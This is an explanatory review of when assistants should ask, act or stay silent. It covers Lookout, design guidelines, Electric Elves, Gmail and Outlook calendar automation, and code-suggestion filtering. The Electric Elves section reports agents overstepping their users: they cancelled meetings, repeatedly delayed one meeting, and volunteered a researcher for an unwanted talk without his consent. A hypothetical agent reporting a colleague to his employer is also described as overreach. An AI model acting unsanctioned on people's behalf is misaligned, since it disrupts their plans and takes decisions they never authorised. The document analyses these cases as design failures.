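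Amershi and colleagues count eight of their guidelines as matching Horvitz's principles. These are presumably the ones on timing, social norms, starting the service, dismissing it, correcting it, limiting it when in doubt, remembering recent interactions and learning from behaviour. They split Horvitz's single 1999 principle on starting and stopping the service into two guidelines so that evaluators could check each separately.

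The guideline on limiting a service when in doubt combines two principles that Horvitz kept separate. Designers following it should either clarify what the user wants or "gracefully degrade" the service. In Lookout, these choices interrupt the user in different ways. If Bob writes "let's meet next week", Lookout can open a window showing that week or ask for a day, which the user may not be able to answer. A designer who follows the guideline still has to choose between them.

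The new list has no separate guideline on whether a service is worth automating. It keeps only part of Horvitz's advice to limit the harm from wrong guesses, in its guidelines on easy dismissal and correction. The most striking omission is the principle of weighing costs, benefits and uncertainties. Amershi and colleagues deliberately excluded it because it governs decisions in the underlying model, and they wanted guidelines that people could check by inspecting an interface.

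This makes sense for their method, because someone who tries Lookout for an hour can see whether it has a way to say no, but not whether its 0.7 threshold came from a careful comparison of harms or a programmer's guess. One participant thought that even judging whether a product limits its service when in doubt would take a long time with the product and perhaps some knowledge of its inner workings. The same criterion removed advice about how much a system should explore in order to learn, and about being especially conservative at the beginning. Both are directly relevant to how many extra questions Lookout should ask a new user.

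As a result, the 2019 list leaves out the one principle for which Horvitz gave a formula. Amershi and colleagues still suggest that designers and model developers work on such decisions together, for example by having a system show several options until it is accurate enough to act by itself.

They also add guidance that the twelve principles don't mention, such as explaining why the system did something, avoiding social bias, and giving users overall control of its behaviour. Lookout's adjustable thresholds already provided some of that control. Another new guideline, "update and adapt cautiously", qualifies Horvitz's advice to keep learning and partly meets Shneiderman's demand for predictability.

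### Are such principles too general to test?

Few designers would argue for automation that adds no value or for a rude assistant. If a product follows the principles and fails, a defender of the principles can always say that its designers applied them badly. Amershi and colleagues themselves cite a warning that design rules are hard to judge without rigorous validation.

Their study partly answers the objection. Practitioners found 277 violations in popular products, so the guidelines do exclude things that companies build. The guideline on explaining the system's behaviour was among the most often violated. Several participants said that the guideline on timing didn't apply to products that respond only when asked, which suggests that Horvitz's third principle matters mainly for assistants like Lookout that step in uninvited.

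People don't always agree on what counts as a violation. One participant thought that navigation couldn't be socially biased, while another objected that a navigation product assumed every pedestrian was healthy. Amershi and colleagues slightly overstate their coverage. They write that participants found an example of every guideline in every product category, but report none for limiting services when in doubt on social networks or for cautious updating in activity trackers. Most participants worked at one large software company, though they included 11 interns from universities around the world.

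The study tested whether practitioners could understand the guidelines and find examples of them, not whether products that follow them serve people better.

The best reply to the objection is that a general principle can lead to a specific experiment. Researchers could test the timing principle by comparing different delays, which Horvitz's study of Lookout did not do. A company could test the cost-benefit principle by comparing thresholds calculated from users' own utilities with a single threshold for everyone. One negative result would count against a particular design, and a long run of them would be a good reason to drop the principle. Researchers could also test a whole list of principles by giving it to half of a group of design teams and having users try every team's product.

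The objection is a fair one against both lists as they stand, because neither Horvitz nor Amershi and colleagues report experiments of this kind. The principles may still be testable. The cost-benefit principle may be the easiest to test, since it yields numerical predictions about when help is worthwhile, although it is also the one that interface inspectors couldn't see.

### A revision for generative systems

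Lookout's designers knew in advance the few things a user might want from it. Designers of a generative system, which can write text or carry out many different tasks, have no such short list. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) argue in *Position: Knowing Isn't Understanding* that this difference exposes a gap in earlier work, including Horvitz's. They acknowledge that mixed-initiative systems address who should act, when and how strongly, but say these systems usually take the definition of the task for granted.

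A user might ask an assistant to arrange lunch with Bob, whose firm is bidding for a contract, without knowing that company policy forbids accepting meals from bidders. The assistant can be almost certain that the user wants a lunch appointment, and can ask whether Thursday or Friday is better, without the policy ever coming up. Kaur and colleagues call such gaps *unknown unknowns*. According to their survey of proactive systems, mixed-initiative designs go further than most because they can draw out wishes that users haven't put into words, but they still don't uncover problems that nobody has thought of.

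Kaur and colleagues propose tying how strongly an agent intervenes to how much it can justifiably claim to understand. They borrow a model from research on initiative at work. The model has fixed duties at its centre, where people should follow the rules, then an area where initiative is welcome because mistakes can be corrected. Anything beyond that is overreach. Filling in a form for lunch with Bob belongs in the middle area, since the user can still change it, while telling Bob's employer that he has offered an improper lunch would be overreach.

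The middle area is close to Horvitz's advice to limit the harm from wrong guesses. Kaur and colleagues add a reason to distrust even a well-calibrated probability, since it can be accurate about the wrong question. In principle, Horvitz's rule could include raising a possible problem as another option with its own utilities. But the program would need to estimate the probability that there is a problem worth raising, and it can't do that for something its model leaves out.

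Kaur and colleagues wrote a position paper that draws on existing research in philosophy, management and computing, and they did not test their proposal. A trial would have to count false alarms as well as useful warnings. An assistant that asked about company policy before every lunch would be asking the needless questions that Horvitz's fifth principle warns against. Kaur and colleagues recognise that speculative suggestions can overwhelm people.

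## Electric Elves: when the user does not answer

When a user ignored Lookout's question, nobody else was affected. In June 2000, a year after Horvitz presented Lookout, a research group at the University of Southern California began using agents whose unanswered questions could delay a meeting for everyone attending. *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes the system, which ran day and night at the university's Information Sciences Institute. Each member of the group had an agent called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant.

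Friday used the calendar, a GPS device, infrared signals inside the building and activity on the user's computer to estimate where its user was. If the user seemed unlikely to reach a meeting in time, Friday could ask whether to delay it, cancel it or let it go ahead without them. The question appeared on the user's workstation, phone or Palm handheld computer. Friday then passed the decision to the other members' agents, which informed their users. It also ordered lunch and bid for its user in the auctions that chose a speaker for the research meeting. In each bid, it stated whether the user was able and willing to give the talk.

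Lookout only prepared a form, which the user could correct before saving. Friday's decisions immediately changed other people's plans, so a mistake was harder to undo. Doing nothing could also be a mistake, because the others might already be waiting in the meeting room.

### Two decision trees and a time-out

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) describes the group's first method for deciding when Friday should ask. It used decision trees, which classify a case by checking one attribute after another. Whenever a decision came up, Friday recorded about a dozen attributes of the situation and asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions by itself in future. A standard learning program called C4.5 used the answers to build an action tree, which predicted what the user would choose, and a permission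 tree, which predicted whether Friday could go ahead without asking.

Early tests were promising, but if the permission tree called for a question, Friday waited for the answer indefinitely. Colleagues turned up at the meeting room and wasted their time waiting for news. The group therefore added a time limit. If the user hadn't answered after five minutes, Friday followed the action tree anyway. This worked better, but once the system was running around the clock it failed badly in several cases, of which Scerri and colleagues list four:

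| What Friday did | Why |
| --- | --- |
| Cancelled Tambe's meeting with the division director | It had learned too general a rule from its training examples |
| Cancelled the group's weekly research meeting | Pynadath's time to answer ran out, and Friday had to choose by itself |
| Delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time | It correctly applied a learned rule that ignored the nuisance to everyone else |
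| Volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give | It had learned too general a rule from a few examples, and the time-out made it act on that rule |

The five-minute limit was far too short for some of these questions. Scerri and colleagues put the average response time at five minutes on a workstation, an hour on a Palm, and about two days when the question was whether to give a talk. If the chance of an answer is the same in every minute, as they assume, then 63% of workstation questions, 8% of Palm questions and 0.2% of questions about talks get an answer within five minutes. Friday asked Tambe before volunteering him, but with that limit it was almost certain to decide for him.

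Unlike Lookout's rule, the failed design did not use utilities. A decision tree trained to predict someone's choices normally counts a wrongly cancelled meeting with the director as one error, the same as a needless five-minute delay. Under Lookout's formula, p* = C/(C + B), Friday would have needed much more certainty before cancelling a meeting. If a wrong cancellation does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, Friday should cancel only when the probability that cancelling is right exceeds 0.95.

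Even so, Lookout's rule might not have prevented all four failures. It compares the options at a single moment, so a five-minute delay may look better than doing nothing each time the choice comes up, even though everyone would have preferred a single hour-long delay to a dozen short ones. The rule also doesn't specify what to do when nobody answers a question.

### Strategies that allow for silence

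Scerri and colleagues' remedy was to have Friday plan a sequence of steps in advance, which they call a *transfer-of-control strategy*. In their notation, H gives the decision to the human, A gives it to the agent, and D gains time by changing the arrangement, usually by postponing the meeting. H(5)A means that Friday asks, waits up to five minutes, and then decides by itself. H alone means that it asks and waits indefinitely. With HDHA, Friday would ask, postpone the meeting, ask again, and then decide by itself.

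The five-minute time-out was itself an H(5)A strategy, and Friday used it for every question. Scerri and colleagues' proposal was to choose among strategies according to four things:

- the expected quality of a decision by the human or the agent at time t, written EQ(t), which includes the harm from possible mistakes
- the probability of an answer at each moment, P(t)
- the *wait cost*, W(t), which is what the team loses by having no decision until time t
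- the cost of a delay and the amount of time it buys

For a strategy that asks the human, waits until time T and then lets the agent decide, the expected utility is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) [EQ_H(t) − W(t)] dt + [1 − ∫₀ᵀ P(t) dt] [EQ_A(T) − W(T)]

The first part covers answers that arrive in time. For each moment up to T, it takes the quality of the user's decision, subtracts the loss from waiting until then, and multiplies the result by the probability that the answer arrives at that moment. The second part takes the quality of Friday's own decision, subtracts the loss from the full wait, and multiplies the result by the probability that no answer arrives.

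Suppose the user's decision is worth 10, Friday's is worth 6, and each minute of waiting subtracts 0.5. These values are invented, but the response times are the Elves' averages. If the user is at a workstation, H(5)A has an expected utility of about 6.9, which is better than the 6 from deciding at once. If the user has only a Palm, the expected utility of H(5)A falls to 3.9, and Friday should decide at once.

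Waiting another minute is worthwhile if the probability of an answer in that minute, multiplied by the benefit of having the user decide, exceeds the wait cost for that minute. At the workstation, the expected benefit is roughly 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and the wait cost is 0.5, so Friday should keep waiting as long as these numbers stay the same, however long the user has already been silent. Scerri and colleagues derive the same result in general. A time limit makes sense only if something changes, for example if the wait cost jumps to 2 per minute when the meeting starts and people are sitting in the room. Friday should take the decision back at that moment, not after a fixed five minutes.

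Postponing the meeting delays that moment but annoys the other people. In the version of the model that Scerri and colleagues examine most closely, the harm from waiting grows exponentially, and a delay is most useful when the chance of an answer is neither very low nor very high. A user who is unlikely to answer probably won't use the extra time, and one who answers quickly doesn't need it. They also show that no strategy is best in every situation and no fixed number of delays is always right.

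### How Friday chose a strategy

Friday chose a strategy using a Markov decision process (MDP), a model made up of possible states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward or penalty for each step. A standard algorithm, value iteration, finds the action in each state that gives the highest expected total reward over the current and later steps. The result is a *policy*, which specifies what to do in every state.

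The model for a single meeting had 2,800 states, mainly because it divided time very finely. A state included the user's location, any response from the user and the time relative to the meeting. Friday gained reward if the meeting took place, and more if its user attended. It lost reward for rescheduling, for keeping people waiting and for contacting the user, with a larger penalty for a phone message than for a dialog box. The designers made the penalty for a fourth delay infinite, which ruled out another run of 50 delays.

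In an example policy from Chalupsky and colleagues, Friday asks the user what to do if they haven't arrived five minutes before the meeting. If the user hasn't answered by the time the meeting is due to start, Friday keeps waiting. Five minutes later, if the user is still missing, it postpones the meeting by 15 minutes without permission.

Users could also forbid or require certain actions. Some users prevented Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime, and others made it ask in situations where they knew they would always answer. Writing such rules was easier than stating probabilities and rewards, much as a Lookout user could set two thresholds instead of six utilities. But nobody could or would supply enough rules to determine everything Friday did. When Scerri and colleagues combined all ten rules their users had written, Friday still had to choose its own action in 1,580 of 2,760 states.

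### Seven months of use

Ten people used the Elves heavily between June and December 2000. Scerri and colleagues report nearly 700 monitored meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of these changes by itself. Chalupsky and colleagues report 1,128 monitored meetings, of which 285 were rescheduled, 230 automatically and 55 by hand. The meetings must have been counted differently in the two articles, but in both, Friday often acted alone and people often stepped in.

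The auctions also worked with little human help. Scerri and colleagues list seven, and the agents picked the speaker in five. The group leader intervened in the other two because of special circumstances, such as a visitor.

According to Scerri and colleagues, Friday never repeated any of the serious failures after the MDP replaced the decision trees. Its remaining mistakes were mostly minor, such as asking a few minutes earlier than necessary. Group members rarely had to email each other about being late any more. But they felt they had less privacy, because Friday posted their locations on a web page. Some also started arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

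This is encouraging evidence from real use, which Horvitz didn't provide for Lookout. But several of the users had built the system, and the group didn't run the two designs side by side. The designers also knew about the earlier failures when they set the penalties. They had made a fourth delay impossible and heavily penalized wrong cancellations, so Friday was unlikely to repeat those mistakes. The record is less informative about failures they hadn't anticipated.

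A later version for travellers had more trouble. In *Beyond the elves*, Knoblock, Ambite and colleagues (2008) admit that its deployment at DARPA, the American defence research agency, didn't go exactly as planned. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a retrospective on the office version, draws lessons about privacy, social norms and when agents should act alone.

### What the experiments add

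Scerri and colleagues also calculated the expected utilities of several strategies, using rough estimates for the office. Some of the results were:

| Meeting and user's location | Decide at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide | Ask, delay, then decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small meeting, user in office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
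| Large meeting, user in office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large meeting, user away from department | 14.6 | −200 quadrillion | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The user was an active participant in the small meetings and a passive one in the large ones. In the last row, asking brings no benefit because an answer is unlikely to come in time. The enormous losses from waiting indefinitely come from the exponential wait costs and aren't realistic, since people would leave the room long before losses grew that large.

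The MDP's choices closely matched these predictions, apart from the delays it often made before asking. In all four cases in the table, it postponed the meeting twice before asking the user. Scerri and colleagues explain that the simpler model leaves out some of the uncertainty that these delays help to reduce. That explanation is reasonable, but the agreement is still less impressive because each delay disrupts other people's schedules.

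Another experiment varied the penalty for rescheduling and counted the states in which Friday's policy was to ask the user. The number was highest at intermediate penalties, where the user's answer matters most. If the penalty is low, Friday can reschedule without asking, and if it is very high, Friday can rule rescheduling out. Lookout's questions are likewise most useful at middling probabilities.

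To check that the Elves weren't a special case, Scerri and colleagues generated random problems with 3 to 25 possible decision makers. In 70% of them, the best strategy handed over the decision more than once. When the penalty for waiting grew very slowly, it was usually best to give the decision to the most capable person and wait. When it grew very quickly, it was usually best to give that person a brief chance and then let the agent decide. Longer strategies were useful mainly between these extremes. The 70% therefore depends on how the researchers chose the random penalties, and it doesn't estimate how often real assistants need to hand over a decision more than once.

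A simple strategy was enough for the auctions. Their circumstances varied little from week to week, so the group replaced the MDP with three lines of code that waited for the team leader's choice and then let the agent decide. In three recorded auctions, the MDP had closed the bidding with 25%, 14% and 29% of the time left. The short program would have closed it with 26%, 20% and 23% left.

### Does the criticism apply to Lookout?

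Scerri and colleagues criticise Lookout for not addressing cases where the user answers late or not at all. They treat asking the user as a strategy of handing over the decision and waiting, and they argue that Horvitz's approach would need changes wherever waiting does substantial harm.

They are right about the formula, in which Horvitz includes no probability that the user will answer. But the program treated silence as a refusal, so in practice it asked, waited and then did nothing. It could do this because nobody else was waiting for the user's reply to the character. Bob might have been waiting to hear about lunch, but Lookout wasn't going to answer him in any case.

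Missing answers can still change whether Lookout should ask. In the earlier worked example, at a goal probability of 0.6, asking has an expected utility of 0.74, while acting and staying silent both have 0.64. The 0.74 assumes that the user answers. Suppose that an unanswered question leaves the user 0.05 worse off than silence would have, because the character was a distraction and achieved nothing. If the probability of an answer is a, whether or not the user wants the calendar, then

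eu(D) = 0.74a + 0.59(1 − a) = 0.59 + 0.15a

This is greater than 0.64 only if a is greater than one third. The range of goal probabilities in which asking is best also shrinks as answers become less likely:

| Probability of an answer | Expected utility of asking at 0.6 | Asking is best between |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.40 and 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.43 and 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 and 0.62 |
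| 1/3 | 0.64 | nowhere |

Lookout's users were reading email at their computers, so most of them could probably have answered. The result also depends on who stays silent. Suppose users answer 80% of the time when they want the calendar and 40% of the time when they don't. Then 64% answer overall, and the expected utility of asking is 0.73, almost as high as if everyone answered. In this example, ignoring an unwanted question is less trouble for the user than saying no to it, and Lookout does the right thing either way.

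These are the response rates from the earlier example, in which silence lowered the goal probability to 0.33. At that probability, opening the calendar has an expected utility of 0.40, compared with 0.80 for leaving the user alone, before subtracting the disutility of asking from both. Lookout was therefore right not to act after a time-out. The same default would have been wrong for Friday, because a user who doesn't answer five minutes before a meeting may be stuck in traffic. If Friday then changed nothing, everyone else would be left waiting.

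A user can also become less likely to answer as an assistant asks more questions. Scerri and colleagues point out that giving a user many decisions at once makes the user less likely to answer any of them promptly, but their model treats each decision separately. If extra questions reduced the probability of an answer from 0.5 to 0.3, Lookout would no longer have a good reason to ask at 0.6, even though each question bothered the user no more than before.

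For any loss k from an unanswered question, asking at 0.6 is best only if a, the probability of an answer, is greater than k/(k + 0.10). If the question holds up a room full of people and k is 0.4, a has to be above 80%. At the Elves' average response time, even a user at a workstation has only a 63% chance of answering within five minutes. An assistant with these utilities should therefore ask more than five minutes before the loss would occur, while a late answer still does little harm, or postpone the meeting first if the loss from postponing is small enough.

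## Gmail and Outlook: calendar help in current products

Electric Elves served a single research group, but Google and Microsoft now include calendar help in Gmail and Outlook, their email programs for the general public. Both programs add some events to the calendar without being asked and offer a button or switch for others. Gmail can also create events when the user tells it to. Neither company's help pages or announcements describe a probability or threshold for any of these features.

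### Bookings that go straight into the calendar

According to Google's *Manage your events from Gmail*, Gmail automatically adds an entry to Google Calendar when a confirmation arrives for a flight, train, bus, hotel or restaurant, or for an event with tickets or registration. It updates the entry if the booking changes. Gmail skips confirmations sent to a mailing list and those where the user was only copied in, presumably because the booking is then more likely to be someone else's. Users can delete an entry or switch off the feature, which is off by default in the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Japan.

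Outlook does much the same for flights, hotels and rental cars, but only for companies on a list of supported senders. The first time it adds events, it sends users a message listing them, according to Microsoft's *Automatically add events from your email to your calendar*. For each type of event, users can choose both a calendar entry and an inbox summary, only the summary, or neither. Outlook also leaves out events that are already over, as Horvitz and Jacobs proposed for Lookout.

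A booking confirmation is much stronger evidence than Bob's lunch invitation, because somebody has already reserved the seat or table and the email normally gives the exact time. A mistake also does limited harm, since both programs keep the details of these entries private by default.

Gmail still makes mistakes, and Google asks users to report entries that have the wrong date or aren't for them. Gmail correctly recognised a flight booking in an email to a writer at Six Colors, a technology website, and added the flight from Bogotá to Medellín to his calendar. But the booking was for another man, who had given the wrong email address. It was the second stray event in the writer's calendar, and he switched the feature off.

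### When strangers could fill the calendar

Google Calendar also showed events from invitations, which arrive as calendar files attached to emails, without asking the user or waiting for a reply. This was convenient when a colleague sent the invitation, but Krebs on Security (2019) pointed out that a spammer needed only the user's email address to put an event in the calendar.

Kaspersky's *Cybercriminals Use Smartphone Calendars to Distribute Scam Offers* (2019) describes attacks that the security company observed throughout May that year. By September, the general press was covering the problem. Alsever (2019), in *Calendar Spam Is on the Rise. Here’s How to Avoid It*, describes many invitations with links to sites that sold things, installed tracking cookies or stole personal information. Ho (2019), in *Google says fix on the way for calendar spam issue*, describes an event notifying users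 that their new iPhone was ready for pickup. Google said that it was working on the problem but gave no date for a fix.

Google Calendar also didn't use evidence Google already had. Android Central's *Google is working to remedy the Google Calendar spam issue* reports that the events appeared even when Gmail had filtered out the email as spam. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users want 80% of the invitations from strangers, and that Gmail's filter catches 95% of the unwanted ones and 1% of the wanted ones. If the filter catches an invitation, the probability that the user wants it drops from 0.80 to 0.04.

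The spam lowered the goal probability in Lookout's rule by making unwanted events more common, and it raised the threshold, C/(C + B), by making each one more harmful. Suppose a user gets 80 invitations from people they know and wants 78 of them, and gets 10 from strangers and wants 8. If adding a wanted event gains the user 1 unit and adding an unwanted one loses 1, the threshold is 0.5, and it makes sense to add everything. Spammers then send 30 more invitations, so the user wants only 8 of the 40 from strangers. If an unwanted event now loses the user 9 units, because it may contain a link to a fake login page, the threshold rises to 0.9.

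| | Before the spam, adding everything | After, adding everything | After, adding only known senders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wanted events added | 86 | 86 | 78 |
| Unwanted events added | 4 | 34 | 2 |
| Loss from each unwanted event | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Total gain | 82 | −220 | 60 |

Either change alone would have ruled out adding strangers' invitations automatically. The extra spam lowers their probability to 0.2, which is below the old threshold of 0.5, and the greater harm raises the threshold to 0.9, which is above their old probability of 0.8.

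The rule does not account for why the spam was sent. Spammers sent invitations because Google Calendar would display them automatically, so the automatic action itself lowered the probability that an invitation was wanted. Even an accurate estimate of that probability, made before spammers noticed the feature, would soon have been much too high.

Lookout was less exposed to this kind of abuse. A spammer could have made Lookout open an appointment form by sending a message about lunch on Thursday, but only after the user opened the message, and the appointment wouldn't have entered the calendar unless the user saved it.

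### Acting only for known senders

Google already let users hide unanswered invitations, and in December 2021 it revised the setting. Google's *Prevent unwanted invitations from being added to your calendar* (2021) announced an option to add events only after the user replied to the emailed invitation. Users had to turn it on, and it didn't remove events already on the calendar. In July 2022, Google's *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar* (2022) announced a less strict option.

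Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* now lists three settings:

| Setting | Invitation from a known sender | Invitation from a stranger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From everyone | Added at once | Added at once |
| Only if the sender is known | Added at once | Added if the user accepts it by email |
| When I respond to the invitation in email | Added after a reply | Added after a reply |

A known sender is someone in the user's contacts or organisation, or someone the user has interacted with before. In Lookout's terms, the middle setting acts on invitations from known senders and asks about those from strangers, with the emailed invitation as the question. As with Lookout, nothing is added to the calendar if the user doesn't answer. Google relies on one fact about the sender, whereas Lookout calculated a probability from the whole message.

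This fact is easy to check and hard for a stranger to fake, but it doesn't always separate wanted invitations from unwanted ones. *Convites desconhecidos no Google Agenda* (2026), in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, points out that a user may miss a job interview or a first meeting with a client, because those invitations often come from people they have never written to. An attacker who takes over a contact's account still counts as known. Google warns that the setting may reveal to senders that they aren't in the user's contacts.

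It is unclear how many people have this protection by default. Android Police reported, the year after the setting appeared, that Google had switched it on for some users. But Berkeley Lab, a California research laboratory, has since warned its staff that Google adds invitations automatically by default, and Techlicious' *Google Calendar is adding scam billing notices to your schedule* described the same default in 2026. The default may differ between accounts, or Google may have changed it back. Some organisations have chosen a default for their users. Mount Holyoke College's *Manage Google Calendar to block spam* lists known senders as the college's default since December 2025.

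The attacks continue, and Google's June 2026 *Our latest fraud and scams advisory* describes an investigation into fake renewal notices in Calendar invitations. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Fake Google Calendar entries give phishing scams a new way*, the security company Sublime Security saw calendar attacks rise by 1,216% between July and August 2026. That figure covers only the attacks Sublime observed, and a large percentage increase can come from a small starting number.

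In August, Google also began letting users block a person in Calendar, which removes the current event and stops new invitations from that person (Google, 2026). The block applies across the user's Google account (Android Authority, 2026). It should work well against one person who keeps sending unwanted invitations, but spammers can avoid it by changing addresses.

Outlook users have had similar trouble. In *Meeting-invite phishing is the latest cybersecurity threat*, Hurley (2026) quotes Thomas Roccia, commenting for Microsoft, as saying that invitations enter the calendar without any action by the user. Hurley also interviewed Bill Holmberg, IT director at a transport company, whose colleagues had followed meeting links to fake login pages. Holmberg turned off automatic acceptance in Outlook for about 225 employees, so genuine invitations are no longer accepted automatically either.

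### Buttons and instructions

For less certain cases, Gmail offers an "Add to calendar" button, which Google (2025) introduced in March 2025. It appears when Gemini, Google's AI assistant, detects calendar-related content in an email, but not for bookings that Gmail has already recognised. The new event doesn't include other guests. The confirmation appears in Gmail's side panel, where users who turn off Google's smart features can't use Gemini. When the button came to phones that August, Google (2025) said that Gemini would offer to add all the events if an email mentioned several. According to both announcements, the feature worked only for emails in English.

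Accounts differ on whether users can check an event before Gmail adds it to their calendar. Google writes that after a click, the panel opens to confirm that the event is already there, whereas Tom's Guide's *Gmail just got a huge AI upgrade* describes a chance to check and edit the details first. If Google's description is right, users can correct a wrong date only after the event has been added. In the new Outlook, a "Show on Calendar" switch appears above emails such as flight bookings. Office Watch's *‘Show in Calendar’ pros, cons and ads in new Outlook* complains that users can't edit the entries it creates, which goes against Horvitz's ninth principle, that people should be able to correct what an assistant has done.

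A second Gmail button helps people agree on a meeting time. Google's *Use Help me schedule to easily set up a meeting time* (2025) describes the button, which appears when Gemini detects that the user is trying to arrange a meeting. If the user clicks it, Gemini suggests times that suit their calendar and the email. The user can add or remove times before putting them in the message. When the recipient picks one, the event goes into both people's calendars. Google's *Use Help me schedule in Gmail to easily set up a meeting* (2026) announced that the feature also works for groups. Gemini takes the guest list from the email thread, and the user can edit the list.

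Users can also directly ask Gemini to create, edit or delete an event, a feature Google (2025) extended to phones in May 2025. As in Lookout's manual mode, the program doesn't have to guess whether the user wants help.

### "How about lunch on Thursday?"

Bob's message isn't a booking confirmation or a formal invitation, so none of the automatic features should act on it. The closest match is "Help me schedule", a button that, according to Google's *Gemini can now help you schedule time with others in Gmail*, appears when a user is replying to an email about finding a time to meet. Bob has already suggested a day, so the button may or may not appear for his message. "Add to calendar" might appear as well, but it would only put lunch in the user's own calendar.

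Lookout would have stayed silent, asked, or filled in a form for Thursday at noon, depending on the goal probability. In each case, Bob would have heard nothing until the user wrote to him. With "Help me schedule", the user might offer Bob noon or one o'clock in the reply, and Bob would create the event for both of them by choosing one.

Waiting until the user starts a reply also avoids much of Lookout's timing problem. Someone who has started to answer Bob has probably finished reading his message, so Gmail doesn't need to predict the delay from the message's length. But the button doesn't help a user who accepts by phone.

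The offer is much less intrusive than a talking character. In the earlier worked example, a needless question lowered the user's utility from 1.0 to 0.8. A small button that the user can ignore might lower it only to 0.99. If the other values stay the same, the threshold between silence and asking falls from 0.40 to about 0.03, and the threshold between asking and acting rises from 0.70 to about 0.75. An assistant with these utilities should show the button for almost any message that might lead to an appointment, and should act unasked a little less often.

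The drawback is that people may not notice the button. If half of the users who want help overlook it and make the entry by hand, the utility of offering it to someone who wants help falls from 0.70 to 0.55. A button is then best between about 0.06 and 0.66, so it remains a good choice for most uncertain cases. Google could check this by counting how many people who ignore the button go on to create the event themselves. Google's and Microsoft's pages on these features give no figures for how often people use them or how often the resulting entries are correct.

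## Code completion: when to show a suggestion

A code-completion tool has to decide whether to show a suggestion almost every time a programmer stops typing. GitHub Copilot, one of the best known, sends the code written so far to a language model and displays the model's continuation in grey at the cursor. The programmer presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing to reject it.

The grey text changes nothing until the programmer accepts it, so it already works as a question. Asking first whether the programmer wants to see a suggestion would take about as much attention as the suggestion itself. The tool should therefore either show the suggestion or withhold it. Checking a suggestion takes time even if the programmer rejects it.

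In *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023), Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues applied a version of Lookout's rule to deciding whether to show a code suggestion. Horvitz was one of the four authors, and they based their graph of two crossing lines on the one in his CHI paper.

### Utility measured in seconds

Mozannar and colleagues measured utility by the programmer's time. A programmer who sees a suggestion first checks it, then either accepts and edits it or rejects it and writes the code by hand. The expected time is

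time if shown = checking + P(accept) × editing + P(reject) × writing

If the tool withholds the suggestion, the programmer only has the writing to do. Waiting for the model also takes time, but only if the programmer has stopped to wait for a suggestion. The tool should show the suggestion if this reduces the total time, which requires the probability of acceptance to be above

P* = (checking + waiting) / (writing − editing)

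This is Lookout's C/(C + B), with C and B measured in seconds. C is the time lost when the programmer rejects a suggestion, and B is the net time saved when they accept one.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a few lines of code take 30 seconds to write, or 5 seconds to check and 10 to edit. If the suggestion appears instantly, the threshold P* is 5/20 = 0.25. If the programmer has to wait 3 seconds for it, P* is 8/20 = 0.40. For a suggestion that takes one second to check and saves half a second of typing, P* is 2, so the tool should never show it, however likely the programmer is to accept it. Real suggestions can be this short. The suggestions that the researchers' model rated most likely to be rejected included single brackets and the ends of words, such as "agonal()" for someone already typing "diagonal()".

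The formula assumes that a rejected suggestion has no effect on the writing that follows. Mozannar and colleagues also derive a version without this assumption. If a rejected suggestion gives the programmer an idea that cuts the writing time from 30 seconds to 27, the threshold in the example falls from 0.25 to 0.12. If it distracts them and adds 3 seconds, the threshold rises to 0.35.

These times proved too difficult to estimate. The researchers' best model of checking time explained only 13% of the variation, hardly better than always guessing the median, and they expected editing and writing times to be even harder to predict. They therefore predicted only the probability of acceptance and compared it with fixed cutoffs. If a cutoff is below the true P* for every suggestion, the tool hides only suggestions that would have wasted time, but nobody can check whether a cutoff meets this condition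 without estimates of the times.

### Predicting acceptance with two models

Generating a suggestion uses computing power, so Mozannar and colleagues wanted to avoid generating suggestions that the tool would then hide. They used a *cascade* of two models. The first estimates the probability of acceptance from the code and the programmer's recent actions. If this estimate is clear enough, the tool uses it to decide. For example, a programmer who has just rejected 30 suggestions in a row will probably reject the next one too. In less clear cases, Copilot generates the suggestion, and the second model makes a new estimate that also considers the suggestion's content.

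The researchers chose the cutoffs so that programmers would have rejected at least a set share of the hidden suggestions, such as 95%. They recommend a keyboard shortcut that shows a hidden suggestion, which would serve the same purpose as Lookout's icon.

The data came from 535 Copilot users at Microsoft, mostly software engineers and researchers, who had agreed to share it. Over two weeks of ordinary work in Python, Copilot showed them 168,807 suggestions, and they accepted about a fifth. Training on this natural mix of accepted and rejected suggestions avoided the distortion that a half-and-half training set like Lookout's would have caused.

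For programmers whose data was not used in training, the second model predicted the response correctly 81.1% of the time, only slightly better than the 78.9% achieved by always predicting rejection. It was more useful for ranking suggestions. Given one accepted and one rejected suggestion, it assigned the accepted one the higher probability 78% of the time, compared with about 63% without information about the suggestion. Its average calibration error was 0.10, which is large when programmers accept only about 20% of suggestions, although Mozannar and colleagues call the model well calibrated.

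The logs also don't record what programmers were doing between keystrokes, such as thinking or reading documentation. In an earlier study, the same researchers asked 21 programmers to review their sessions and label what they were doing at each point. Adding these labels raised prediction accuracy from 61.9% to 83.6%. The gain may be overstated, because the programmers already knew which suggestions they had accepted when they chose the labels. A real tool would also have to infer the activity from something it can observe. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) describes a system that uses typing behaviour for this, withholding suggestions during rapid typing or frequent corrections.

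### What the filter would have hidden

Mozannar and colleagues evaluated the cascade retrospectively by calculating which suggestions the filter would have hidden among those that programmers had already accepted or rejected. One setting would have hidden 25.3% of the suggestions, of which programmers had rejected 94.7%, and avoided generating 12.9%. A stronger setting, chosen without trying to reduce the number of suggestions generated, would have hidden 52.9%, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%.

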